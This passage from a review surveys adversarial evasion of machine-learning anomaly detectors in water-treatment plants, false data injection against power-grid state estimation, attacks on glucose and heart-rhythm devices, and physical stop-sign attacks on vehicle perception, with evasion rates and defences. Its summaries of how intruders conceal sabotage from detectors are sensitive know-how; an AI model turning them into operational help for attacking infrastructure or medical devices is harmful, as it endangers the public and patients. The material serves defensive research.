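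Averaging over sensors dilutes an error on only one of them. If readings run from 0 to 1 and one of 82 sensors is off by 0.5, its squared error adds only 0.25/82, or about 0.003, to ε. One of Kravchik and Shabtai's methods avoids this by comparing the largest scaled difference on any single sensor with the threshold.

The approach needs no examples of attacks, which are hard to collect without damaging a plant. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, trained the autoencoder detector on both WADI and BATADAL. Even when nobody tried to evade it, its recall, the share of moments under attack that it labels "attack", was only 0.68 on WADI and 0.60 on BATADAL.

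### Hiding an attack with and without knowledge of the detector

Erba and colleagues then asked how far an intruder could lower that recall. The intruder in their study is already disturbing the process and can alter readings on the way from the plant's controllers to the control room, where the detector runs. The controllers still receive the true readings.

The white-box attacker knows the detector completely, including its threshold. The black-box attacker knows only the detector's general type and has recorded normal traffic from the plant. NIST would call this attacker grey-box, since the recordings resemble the training data. Neither attacker queries the live detector, because a failed attempt could set off the alarm. For comparison, the researchers also tested replays, in which the attacker knows nothing about the detector and resends old, normal readings. The table shows the detector's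 recall.

| Readings the attacker can alter | Data | No concealment | Replay | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | BATADAL | 0.60 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| All | WADI | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| One controller's | BATADAL | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| One controller's | WADI | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

An attacker who controls every sensor reading gains nothing from knowing how the detector works, because replaying earlier readings evades it at least as well. This knowledge helps when access is limited, at least on WADI, where a white-box attacker reduced the detector's recall to 0.12 by altering only 4 of the 82 sensors. A black-box attacker who could observe and alter only one controller's sensors was less successful, with the detector's recall at 0.39 on BATADAL and 0.45 on WADI.

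In one series of tests on BATADAL, Erba and colleagues picked the sensors to suit the attacker and found that replays failed unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the readings. They conclude that replays need this much control because the replayed values otherwise don't fit the true ones around them. But the threshold doesn't hold in general, since replaying one controller's readings on the same network cut recall from 0.60 to 0.36, and replaying three well-chosen sensors on WADI also lowered it.

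After eavesdropping on only 16 hours of normal WADI data, a black-box attacker who controlled all readings reduced recall to 0.24, lower than with the full two weeks of data. An operator may therefore have less than a day to notice an intruder listening before the attack.

Recall is the fraction of attack moments that the detector flags, rather than the fraction of attacks it detects. A ten-minute attack on WADI contains 600 one-second moments, and at a recall of 0.12 the detector would flag about 72 of them on average. A single alarm may be enough to alert an operator, so a recall of 0.12 doesn't mean that 88% of attacks would go unnoticed.

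The researchers also ran the detector live at WADI. It caught four of five manipulations of the plant when they were not concealed, but none when either the white-box or the black-box attacker concealed them. The black-box method altered each set of readings in about 5 milliseconds, well within the 10 seconds between readings. However, the attacker in this test could alter all 62 readings, and the researchers simulated the alteration instead of breaking into the network. The live test therefore confirms the speed of the attack but not the results for attackers with limited access.

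### Hiding an attack from start to finish

Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, set the attacker a stricter goal: to keep the detector from raising an alarm at any point during the attack. The detector was a neural network that predicts SWaT's next readings. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector and usually also had a model that predicted the plant's future states exactly, apart from random sensor noise.

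When the detector monitored 12 sensors, it caught 24 of 34 unconcealed attacks. (The researchers merged two pairs of back-to-back attacks, which reduced the total from 36.) The attacker hid 23 of those 24 by controlling 2.87 sensors on average. When the detector monitored 26 sensors and actuators, it caught 29 attacks, and the attacker hid 27 of them using 3.74 devices on average. Replays needed 10.26 devices on average and failed to hide six attacks.

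The averages cover a wide range, and attacks that disturb much of the plant are harder to hide. In the 12-sensor test, attacks that had set off alarms on fewer than six sensors took 1.4 compromised sensors to hide on average, while those that had set off more took 5.63. The attacker in this study could choose the best sensors anywhere in the plant, whereas a real intruder may be limited to those handled by one controller.

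Zizzo and colleagues then trained a second detector with the same design and data and tested the altered readings on it without adjusting them. The second detector missed 18 of the 23 successful attacks with 12 sensors and 15 of the 27 with 26 devices. Keeping the trained parameters secret would therefore have stopped some of these attacks, but fewer than half.

In these studies, the intruder's access matters more than their skill with neural networks. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) notes that Erba et al. and Zizzo et al. both assume an adversary who can rewrite the values that field devices report.

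### Whether an attacker has to know the plant's physics

Giving the attacker an exact model of the plant is a strong assumption. A simpler method from Zizzo and colleagues worked without one but still required a copy of the detector's model. The attacks in *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) required neither. The attacker had only recordings of normal operation and did not know the plant's physics or the detector's thresholds. The false signals were prepared in advance, and most were so crude that a human operator could easily spot them.

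They tested four published detectors that did not use deep learning. The recall figures below are for the most successful false signals.

| Detector | Test data | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of one sensor over time | SWaT, one sensor | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Rules mined from normal data | BATADAL, all 43 values | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Prediction of one sensor from its past | BATADAL, one sensor | 0.28 | 0.00 |
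| Support vector machine on three sensors at two times | SWaT simulator | 1.00 | 1.00, unless the attacker replays all three sensors |

The last detector, a classifier that separates normal data from attack data, resisted the crude signals because it checked several sensors together and tracked how they changed over time. When Erba and Tippenhauer retrained it without either feature, its recall fell to zero against some of these signals. The other three detectors had learned which values are common, but not how the plant moves from one state to the next.

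An attacker can evade those three detectors without knowing the physics of the process. The result is weaker evidence about the methods as published, because Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild two of the detectors from their descriptions and could not reproduce the rule-based detector's original results on SWaT or WADI. The one-sensor detector was also weak on BATADAL before any attempt to evade it, detecting only 8 of the 14 attacks. The support vector machine's success does not prove that it is robust, because the study did not include attacks on it that used knowledge of its internals or a surrogate model.

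### The dispute over resilience

Kravchik and Shabtai reached the opposite conclusion about neural-network detectors. They gave their attacker full knowledge of the detector and tried to disguise 18 SWaT attacks that relied on false sensor readings. When the detector modelled only one sensor, the attacker could find readings that evaded it and should still have drained a tank. When it modelled just one more value, disguising the attack also removed its harmful effect. Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that physical laws, the continuity of signals and the controllers' own logic constrain the attacker too tightly to both evade detection and cause damage.

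Erba and Tippenhauer reply, in one sentence of their literature review, that the study "weakened" the attacker from Erba and colleagues to demonstrate robustness. The study's attacker does differ from the original in several ways.

| | Erba and colleagues | Kravchik and Shabtai |
|---|---|---|
| Where the false readings enter | Between the controllers and the control room | Before the controller |
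| What the controller receives | True readings | The same false readings as the detector |
| What does the damage | A separate manipulation of the process | The controller's reaction to the false readings |
| What the false readings have to do | Silence the detector | Silence the detector and cause the damage |
| Knowledge of the detector | Complete, or only its general type | Complete |
| Control over sensors | All, a chosen few or one controller's | Can alter several |
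| Tests | Recordings from WADI and BATADAL, and live runs at WADI | Recorded SWaT attacks only |

The criticism that Kravchik and Shabtai weakened their attacker is correct about its access but not its knowledge. Their attacker knows as much about the detector as the white-box attacker and far more than the black-box one, but it cannot send different data to the controller and the detector. Zizzo and colleagues describe the difference in the same way, and add that this attacker even knew the plant's future states perfectly.

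Kravchik and Shabtai call their version more realistic because an attacker can tamper with a remote sensor without taking over the plant's internal network. That may well be easier, but their paper also cites Stuxnet, a real attack that deceived the monitoring system separately.

The findings are compatible. Evading a detector is easy for an intruder who can rewrite only what the detector receives, but much harder if the false readings must also mislead the controller. The evidence for the first claim is stronger, because several teams evaded several detectors and one team did so on a running plant. The second claim relies on a failed search for attacks, and in image recognition many defences looked robust until someone searched harder. Kravchik and Shabtai give examples but no success rate across the 18 attacks, and they acknowledge that other attacks might succeed and that the real plant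 might not respond as their model predicts.

If both claims are right, the detector's position matters as much as its design. An operator could feed the detector from the same wires as the controllers, so an intruder could no longer deceive the two separately. Erba and colleagues note that authenticating every sensor signal would stop their attack at the process level but would hinder normal operation. Old field devices often do not support authentication.

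### Rules, noise, generated samples and digital twins

A physical invariant is a relation that always holds in a working plant. For example, a tank's level rises only if more water flows in than out. Many plants already have rule checkers based on such relations. In tests on an industrial detector for SWaT, *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) found that rule checkers caught 88.12% of the adversarial attacks. The study then tested an adaptive attacker who did not know the rules but could find out whether data passed them. Altering the data to pass made the attack less effective against the neural network behind the checker, and the network's accuracy rose to 86.11%.

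This is one of the few defences here tested against an adaptive attacker, and combining the two kinds of check helped. By contrast, the recall of the rule-based detector in Erba and Tippenhauer's tests fell to 0.01 when the attacker controlled just 4 of 43 values. Rules evidently help only if they apply to the false data, and rules that software mines from recordings may not cover conditions that never occurred in those recordings.

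Kravchik and Shabtai found that adding random noise to the detector's input also made the detector harder to evade, because the noise in the actual test differed from the noise during the attacker's preparation. They give no figure for this effect and did not test an attacker who allowed for noise by aiming for a larger safety margin. Zizzo and colleagues' attacker did leave such a margin for ordinary sensor noise, and noise caused only one of 24 attacks to fail in one test and two of 29 in the other.

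Adversarial training does not fit reconstruction-based detectors well, because they learn from normal data only. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, instead trained ordinary two-class classifiers on normal SWaT data and 112,480 generated attack samples. They report 95% accuracy in detecting real attacks. But 88% of the test records are normal, so one of their three classifiers was 88% accurate without ever raising an alarm.

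| Classifier | Attack records caught, worst run | Attack records caught, best run | Accuracy, best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 46 of 53,900 | 31,973 (59%) | 95% |
| Random forest | 0 | 0 | 88% |
| Gradient boosting | 33,664 (62%) | 34,060 (63%) | 95% |

Mustafa and colleagues also report recall of 0.99 or 1.0 for all three classifiers, but they count normal records as the positive class, so this recall measures how well the classifiers recognise normal data. Gradient boosting caught 63% of attack records with no false alarms. The attacks were not entirely new to it, because the generated samples were altered versions of records from the same four days used for testing, so the result is less impressive than it would be for new attacks. The researchers did not try to evade the finished classifiers.

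A digital twin is a model of the plant that runs alongside it and constantly corrects itself with live readings. Kreso, Tarif and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, compare the twin's last 60 prediction errors with its usual errors. For a single sensor, their score is

½(s − 1 + m² − ln s),

where m is how far the average error has moved, in standard deviations, and s is the variance of the recent errors divided by their usual variance. If nothing has changed, m = 0, s = 1 and the score is 0. A shift of one standard deviation gives 0.5. The score also rises if errors become unnaturally steady. With many sensors, it takes account of whether their errors move together as usual, so it can react to a conspiracy of readings that each look normal.

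The twin takes 0.12 milliseconds per step on an ordinary processor, about 1/600 of the time a transformer-based detector took. In one slow SWaT attack, it raised the alarm after 43.5 seconds, compared with 88. Although the paper's title includes the word "stealthy", Kreso and colleagues tested the twin only on the recorded attacks, none of which was designed to evade it. Its resistance to an attacker who knows how it works is therefore unknown.

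### The same recordings, very different scores

The scores for digital twins are also hard to compare with earlier ones. The usual measure, F1, ranges from 0 to 1 and combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are genuine. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security in Water Systems* (Homaei, Tarif and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher F1 scores than the 2026 twin achieved. The studies share two authors, and the 2026 study cites the 2025 one but leaves its scores out of the comparison table. The table includes principal component analysis (PCA), a decades-old statistical method that summarises linked readings with fewer numbers.

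| Detector | Source of the score | F1 on SWaT | F1 on WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Earlier study quoted by Kravchik and Shabtai | – | 0.10 |
| PCA | Kreso and colleagues | 0.651 | 0.395 |
| PCA | Kravchik and Shabtai | 0.817 | 0.653 |
| Autoencoder | Kravchik and Shabtai | 0.844 | 0.750 |
| Transformer | Kreso and colleagues | 0.825 | 0.602 |
| Digital twin, 2026 | Kreso and colleagues | 0.832 | 0.615 |
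| Causal digital twin, 2025 | Homaei and colleagues | 0.944 | 0.902 |

Different teams report scores from 0.10 to 0.653 on WADI for essentially the same old method, a far larger difference than the 0.013 by which the 2026 twin beats the transformer. Much of the difference probably comes from how each team prepared the data. Several SWaT sensors behaved differently in the last four days than in the first seven, even when no attack was under way. Kravchik and Shabtai removed such sensors after comparing the two periods, which an operator installing a detector couldn't do because the later readings wouldn't exist yet. They also found that SWaT scores improved when they calculated the detector's error statistics from the test period. Zizzo and colleagues object that using test-period statistics amounts to peeking at the test data. They kept only flows, levels, pumps and valves, which had drifted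 less.

Some tests use only a small part of a recording. *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026) tested its detector on four attack scenarios in a short stretch of the SWaT data set.

### From a small plant to a working utility

A SWaT recording has hundreds of thousands of rows but only 36 attacks, and the rows within an attack resemble one another, so the number of attacks is a better measure of how much evidence the recording provides. In a study by Zizzo and colleagues, one detector caught 29 of 34 attacks. Its true detection rate for attacks of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 95%. Even this range assumes that future attacks will resemble those the researchers chose, and real intruders may choose different ones.

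The testbed's small size and short recording add to the uncertainty. SWaT can produce five gallons of treated water a minute, according to Mustafa and colleagues, and its recording of normal operation lasts a week. At a utility, seasons, repairs and equipment changes can all alter normal operation. If readings at a small, closely supervised plant drifted within 11 days, detectors at a utility would need regular retraining, which gives an intruder a chance to corrupt the training data. An August 2026 test of eleven detectors with contaminated SWaT training data found that good scores on clean data did not imply robustness (*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, 2026).

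Short recordings also give little information about false alarms, since a useful detector may raise only a few a month. Erba and colleagues ran their live detector for seven hours without any attack, and it raised two false alarms of ten minutes each.

Like the image benchmarks, the recordings are more useful for ruling detectors out than for approving them. If crude signals stop a detector from raising alarms on data from a small plant, nobody should trust it at a large one without a good explanation of why it would do better.

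A recording also cannot include the people in the control room, who might notice the crude signals that fooled Erba and Tippenhauer's detectors. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025), which simulated attacks and surveyed real incidents, found that manual intervention had so far prevented contamination, although attackers could already disrupt plants' internal operations. A test of an evasion attack at a staffed plant would have to measure how long the operators took to notice the attack, as well as whether the detector raised an alarm.

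## Simulation studies of power grids and medical devices

Researchers cannot safely send false data to a working power grid or to a patient's insulin pump, so nearly all the evidence on both comes from simulations and recorded data. Most grid studies use the IEEE test systems, which are standard models of transmission networks. Each model is named for its number of buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. The models in these studies have 14 to 300 buses, while a national grid can have thousands.

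### How operators check a grid's measurements

Meters send power flows and voltages to a control centre, where state estimation software looks for the grid state that best fits all the measurements. The state is the voltage at every bus and its phase angle, which is the timing of the alternating voltage relative to a reference bus. Operators use the result to decide which generators should run and whether the grid could cope with losing a line.

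There are more measurements than unknowns, so the software can also check whether the measurements agree with one another. Write zᵢ for measurement i, ẑᵢ for the value that the estimated state implies for it, and σᵢ for the typical size of that meter's random error. With m measurements, the total mismatch is

J = ((z₁ − ẑ₁)/σ₁)² + … + ((zₘ − ẑₘ)/σₘ)².

In *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) simulated a 14-bus grid with 68 measurements and 27 unknowns. In normal operation, J averages about 68 − 27 = 41. The classical bad-data check raises an alarm when J exceeds 56.9, which should happen by chance about 5% of the time.

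A broken meter's reading is usually inconsistent with the others, which raises J, the measure of mismatch between the measurements and the estimated state. In 2009, Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed that an attacker who knows the grid's layout and line properties can make the estimated state wrong without changing J, by altering several measurements so that they remain consistent.

Researchers added learned classifiers because false data that fits the equations may still differ from normal operation. In tests by Liu and colleagues, classifiers trained on this older type of false data detected it with F1 scores of 0.96 or more. An attacker can also try to evade the classifier, but the perturbation must keep the measurements consistent with one another, or the classical check will detect it.

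### What the attacker has to know

*Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) and *Pseudo-Feature Padding* (Riya, Hoque and colleagues, 2026) assume that the attacker knows the grid's equations and has full knowledge of the original classifier. The attacker in Liu and colleagues' study needs neither kind of knowledge. This attacker trains a neural network on past measurements to generate realistic new ones, and substitutes these for the real data being sent to the control centre.

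*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) says that the standard assumption in this field is that attackers have full, current knowledge of the grid's layout, which is difficult to acquire in practice. In the paper's simulations, attackers with partial knowledge were the easiest to detect because they made large changes that were inconsistent with one another.

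Full knowledge of a utility's classifier is also hard to get without breaking into the control centre or having inside help, and an intruder with that much access might be able to falsify the estimate directly. Past measurements are easier to get, as they were in the water-plant studies, but the attacker in Liu and colleagues' study also has to replace the live data.

The table compares three defences. Each study used different false data, so the detection rates do not rank them.

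| Defence | What the attacker knows | What the attacker does not know | Detection before | Detection after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving target | Old line settings and the original classifier | New line settings and new classifiers | About 0%, by design | More than 99% |
| Padding | The grid's equations, the classifier and its training data | That the defender pads the input | 30% to 40% | 92% to 96% |
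| Missing-noise test | Past measurements | The grid's equations, and that the operator tests for missing noise | 1% to 5% | 89% to 99% |

### Changing the grid and its classifiers

In a moving target defence, the operator keeps changing the system so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. Chen and colleagues change both the grid and the classifier. Some transmission lines have devices that can adjust the line's reactance, a property that affects how power divides between lines. Adjusting it changes the equations that link the measurements, so false data designed for the old equations no longer fits.

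The operator then retrains the classifier for the new settings and makes ten variants of it. Each starts with small random changes to its parameters and trains on different false data, and some also go through adversarial training. A majority vote of the variants determines whether to raise an alarm, so a perturbation that fools one variant is less likely to fool the whole system. The operator replaces all ten the next time the settings change.

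Chen and colleagues simulated grids with 14, 30 and 118 buses. On the 14-bus grid, they also compared the detection rate with the computing time and the increase in generation cost. Changing the lines raises this cost because it moves the grid away from its cheapest operating point.

| Defence on the 14-bus grid | Detection | Computing time | Extra generation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten classifiers, grid unchanged | 94.2% | 64 minutes | None |
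| Large change to the grid, classical check only | More than 99% | None | 1.6% |
| Large change to the grid, one retrained classifier | More than 99% | 19 seconds | 1.6% |
| Small change to the grid, ten classifiers | More than 99% | 26 minutes | 0.1% |

A large enough change to the grid therefore works even without a learned classifier. With the classifiers, a small change is enough, which makes the defence cheaper. On a system that spends $1 billion a year on generation, the difference between 1.6% and 0.1% is $15 million a year. Chen and colleagues leave out the cost of the line devices because they assume the grid already has them.

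They also tested four fixed defences, including two forms of adversarial training, and none detected any of the adversarial false data. But the attacker in those tests knew the current version of each defence, whereas the attacker facing the moving target knew only the old grid and the original classifier. The results therefore show the benefit of making an attacker's knowledge out of date, but not how well the moving target works against an attacker who learns of each change.

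An attacker could try to relearn the settings from new measurements, but Chen and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that changing the settings every few hours would leave too little time. These changes would not stop an intruder who can read the new settings in the control centre, and an attacker who obtained all ten current classifiers could design false data against the whole set. The study did not test either case.

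### Padding the classifier's input

Riya and colleagues instead add made-up features to the classifier's input. For each set of measurements, a tree-based model identifies the features that matter least to the decision. The software then draws random values that resemble those features and appends them to the input as padding. The classifier trains on padded inputs, and every new input gets fresh padding. This makes perturbations designed for the unpadded classifier less effective and requires no change to the meters.

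On simulated grids with 14, 30, 118 and 300 buses, the unprotected classifier detected 30% to 40% of the adversarial false data, and the padded classifier detected 92% to 96%. A classifier with adversarial training detected only 59% to 64%. In Hoque and colleagues' simulations, adversarial training raised recall from 0.26 to only 0.53 against evasion attacks that satisfied the grid's equations.

However, padding every input with zeros worked about as well as the new method, with detection rates of 93% to 95%. It was slightly better on two of the four grids and slightly worse on the other two, so the random, realistic values made no clear difference against this attacker. Riya and colleagues expect their defence to hold against an attacker who knows about the padding, because random values are less predictable than zeros, but they did not test this. Earlier defences that altered images before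 classification also looked strong until attackers took the alteration into account.

The paper's mathematical argument is also weak. It claims that padding breaks the agreement that lets false data pass the classical check, but padding changes only the classifier's input, not the grid's equations or the check itself. Three of the paper's references have placeholder authors, such as "Author, A. and Collaborator, B." The measured improvement may well be real, but an independent team should repeat the test before a utility relies on the result.

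### Testing for missing noise

Liu and colleagues found that generated false data can be too clean, with measurements that agree with one another better than real ones do. A neural network trained to reproduce past measurements cannot predict each meter's random error, so its output omits most of that error.

As a result, J is unusually low, and the classical check raises an alarm only when J is high. On the 14-bus grid, the median J was 40.2 for normal data and between 1.9 and 10.0 for three types of generated data. On the 118-bus grid, the median was 354.7 for normal data and between 8.0 and 16.0 for generated data. The new test also raises an alarm when J is too low, with both limits set from normal measurements. It requires no examples of attacks and takes less than a millionth of a second.

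The classical check detected 1% to 5% of the generated data, about the same as its false alarm rate. The new test detected 89% to 93% on the smaller grid and 99% on the larger one. It also flagged about 4% of normal measurements, slightly fewer than the classical check did. At one estimate a minute, that would be about 58 false alarms a day, so a control room would probably want stricter limits, which would detect less of the generated data.

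These results depend on the kind of meter noise. When Liu and colleagues replaced the usual bell-shaped noise with other kinds, including noise correlated between meters, detection of one type of generated data fell to 70–88%. A classifier trained on 100 labelled examples each of normal and generated data still detected about 99% of that type, though with more false alarms.

A follow-up published the next month, *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026), tested whether detection still works when an operator switches lines in or out. A detector that used only J and was trained on one layout kept average F1 scores above 0.98 on other layouts of four test grids. On the 14-bus grid, the score of a classifier trained on the raw measurements fell from 0.75 to zero. The paper also proves that average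 J is lower for generated data than for normal data in any layout, provided the generated data is sufficiently less noisy. The experiments do not measure whether this exact condition holds.

The false data in the follow-up caused a median error of 4.9 megawatts in the estimated flow on the most affected line, or about 16% of that flow. The normal error was 0.3 megawatts. An operator who trusted such an estimate could overload a line, but the simulation did not include the operator's response.

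Neither study tested an attacker who knows about the missing-noise test and tries to give the false data normal-looking noise. The October study did test whether a generator could evade both this test and the classical check if its training stopped early, while its output was still rough. It could not, because the missing-noise test still detected at least 73% of the false data whenever the classical check missed nearly all of it.

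### False data that keeps the real noise

The missing-noise test cannot detect an attack that alters real measurements instead of replacing them, because the real noise remains. In one of Hoque and colleagues' simulations, J averaged 43.6 both with and without such an attack, although the attack shifted one estimated phase angle by 4 degrees.

They also tried two tests that follow the estimates over time. The first compares each estimate with a forecast based on recent estimates. It detects sudden changes but can miss slow ones, because the forecast gradually adapts to the false values. The second learns which combinations of voltages and angles occur in normal operation and measures how far each estimate lies from them, so the speed of the change matters less.

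At the slowest change tested on the 14-bus grid, the forecast test detected 10% of the 50 attacks and the test of normal combinations detected all of them. On the 118-bus grid, the two tests detected 14% and 48%. Results from a small grid can therefore overstate detection on a larger one. The attacks distorted only one phase angle, and an attacker who coordinated changes at several buses might stay closer to normal combinations. Hoque and colleagues leave a full test of that to later work.

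### Near-copies in the training and test data

A detector can also score well because the test is too easy. Measurements taken half a second apart are often almost the same. If researchers shuffle a recording before dividing it into training and test data, the test data will contain near-copies of training examples. This problem, called data leakage, means a model can do well by memorizing the training examples.

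Hoque and colleagues measured how the split between training and test data affects a classifier's score, using a public recording of network traffic and electrical measurements that covers normal operation and five kinds of attack. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had an F1 score of 0.96, averaged over the six classes, when the data was shuffled. It scored 0.93 when blocks of time were kept together, which removes most of the near-copies shared between training and test data. When it trained only on earlier data and was tested on the period that followed, it averaged 0.88, and it scored 0.80 on the final quarter of the recording.

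Leakage therefore accounts for about 0.03 of the drop, which is within the variation between test blocks. Most of the remaining drop probably comes from changes in the data over time. Scores tended to fall for later test periods even though the models had more training data by then. Other types of model also did worse.

| Model | Shuffled data | Tested on later data |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.96 | 0.88 |
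| Gradient boosting | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Neural network, one time window | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Neural network, five time windows | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.79 |

The model that scored best on shuffled data ranked only third on later data, and its score fell the most. A utility that chose a detector by its score on shuffled data would have picked this model.

Even the lower scores may be too high. The recording provided 1,529 half-second windows, about 13 minutes in all. Each kind of attack came from a separate session, so a model could learn to recognise the session instead of the attack, and testing on later data from the same session does not prevent this. The random forest detected every window of false data in one test, but that data was crude and made the electrical current vary far more than usual.

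Simulations can avoid near-copies, but they may also leave out change over time. Chen and colleagues drew each simulated load independently at random. They expect similar results with real load records because their method does not use the order of the measurements. The drop from 0.96 to 0.80 is a reason to doubt this, since a detector that ignores the order of measurements can still fail when the grid's normal operation changes.

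### Glucose readings and insulin doses

There is much less research on medical devices. The most developed example concerns diabetes, where a sensor under the skin sends glucose readings to a phone. *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the phone forwards the readings to an online service, where an anomaly detector checks them and a neural network predicts future glucose levels. The phone then recommends an insulin dose, which the patient can approve.

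An attacker who makes the network predict high glucose for a patient whose level is normal or low could cause the system to recommend insulin that the patient does not need. Too much insulin lowers blood glucose and can be fatal. *Learning from the Good Ones* (2025) tested this kind of attack.

Elnawawy and colleagues assume that the attacker can change readings between the sensor and the phone and can read other data on the phone, which helps keep the false readings plausible. Some of the attacks also require full knowledge of the prediction network. Someone who targets a particular patient, or who finds a flaw in a widely used app, is more likely to gain this much access to one person's devices than a passing stranger is.

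Elnawawy and colleagues train the anomaly detector only on patients whose predictions the attack affects least, and add some attacked readings from the same patients. People's glucose varies for many reasons, including food, exercise and illness, so a detector trained on all patients may accept too wide a range as normal. Across recorded data on glucose, deaths in hospital and sepsis, the defence raised recall by an average of 16.2% when the attacker did not know the prediction network and 3.93% when the attacker did.

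The anomaly detector missed some attacks even though the attacker in these tests did not know it existed. An attacker who tried to evade it would probably get more through. The glucose data also came from only 12 people, and the selected training set contained a quarter of the available samples. Patients with unusual readings are the most likely to be left out of training, so a manufacturer would need to check that they do not get more false alarms. No patient received a wrong dose in these experiments, and the harm is inferred from how the system is meant to work.

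In *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*, Bird, Mohan and colleagues (2026) tested part of that chain with real hardware. Pumps mixed a glucose solution to match a simulated patient's blood glucose, and a commercial sensor measured the solution. An open-source controller calculated the insulin dose, which changed the simulated patient's glucose. When a phone app replaced the sensor's readings with higher ones, the controller recommended more insulin. The average difference between the sensor's readings and the simulated patient's glucose rose from 3.6% to 18.8%.

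The experiment used one simulated patient and one meal, repeated three times, with no anomaly detector. It shows that false readings can reach the dose calculation through real equipment, but it did not test whether they could evade a classifier. Adding a detector to the same rig would let researchers test both together without risk to a patient.

Wrong sensor readings can be deadly even without an attacker. Bird and colleagues cite a manufacturer's recall of glucose sensors that had shown falsely low values and left patients with high blood glucose for days. There were reports of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths.

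### Heart rhythms and brain signals

Heart-rhythm classifiers label electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification* cites two that correctly labeled 98.1% and 99.4% of the ordinary recordings in a standard five-category data set. Xintian Han and colleagues showed in 2020 that an attacker with full knowledge of a neural network that does this could make it misclassify ECGs by adding smooth perturbations that looked natural to doctors.

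An attacker would still have to get the perturbation into the signal. Changing a live recording is harder than changing a stored file, because a perturbation designed for one heartbeat may not work on the next. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* notes that for some networks a single perturbation works on any input, which would remove that difficulty. A false "normal" could delay treatment. A doctor who reads the trace might notice the mistake, but a device that acts automatically has no such check.

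Brain-computer interfaces turn brain signals into text or commands. In 2021 Xiao Zhang and colleagues found that tiny perturbations to recorded brain signals could make a spelling program choose the attacker's letters instead of the user's. A user who cannot speak or move could then lose control over what they appear to say. Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, warn that security research is far behind the devices, some of which have now passed clinical trials or reached consumers.

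## Physical tests of perception on research systems

Researchers can test attacks on a car's cameras and lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser pulses) more safely than attacks on a power grid or an insulin pump, because an altered sign on a private road endangers nobody. Yet when Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on autonomous vehicles' perception in *SoK*, they found that most had used recorded data or simulation instead of physical tests.

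### Why an effect can vanish outside the image file

A perturbation in an image file reaches the model exactly as the attacker computed it, but distance alone can remove one on a road sign. For a camera with a focal length equivalent to 2,000 pixels, a sign 75 cm wide spans 150 pixels at 10 metres but only about 38 at 40 metres. At 40 metres each pixel averages over a patch 2 cm wide, so finer details disappear before the model receives the image. A slanted view narrows the sign further, and sun, shade and dirt change its brightness and contrast.

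*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes other obstacles. Printers cannot reproduce every colour and get others slightly wrong. The attacker cannot control the background, which changes as the car moves. A change too faint for people to notice may also be too faint for the camera to record, so physical attacks tend to use visible changes that look innocent, such as graffiti.

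The camera's processor also alters the image before the model receives it. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, note that many manufacturers keep this processing secret, so an attacker can't compute the final image in advance.

*DepthVanish* (2025) reports that patterns which misled depth estimates in image files did poorly as patches in real scenes. A different design then fooled a commercial depth camera, so the early failure came from one design rather than a general barrier to physical attacks.

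Bad conditions don't always hinder the attacker. In severe sun glare, a perception system tested in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) did not reliably detect an altered stop sign from far enough away for the car to respond safely.

### The stop-sign study

Eykholt and colleagues ran the best-known physical test, which they presented at a conference in 2018. They built two road-sign classifiers, one trained on US signs and one on German signs with US stop signs added. The attacker had full knowledge of both classifiers and tried to make them label a stop sign as a particular speed limit sign.

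For the stationary test, the researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle. For the drive-by test, they mounted a phone in a car, filmed from about 75 metres away while driving at up to 32 km/h, and classified every tenth frame. Each photograph or sampled frame counted as one attempt, which succeeded only if the classifier returned the speed limit the attacker had chosen.

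| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary photographs | Frames from the moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | US signs | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

The classifier for US signs labelled the unaltered stop sign correctly in every photograph and frame, so the stickers caused the errors. The study showed that ordinary changes in viewpoint do not always protect a moving camera.

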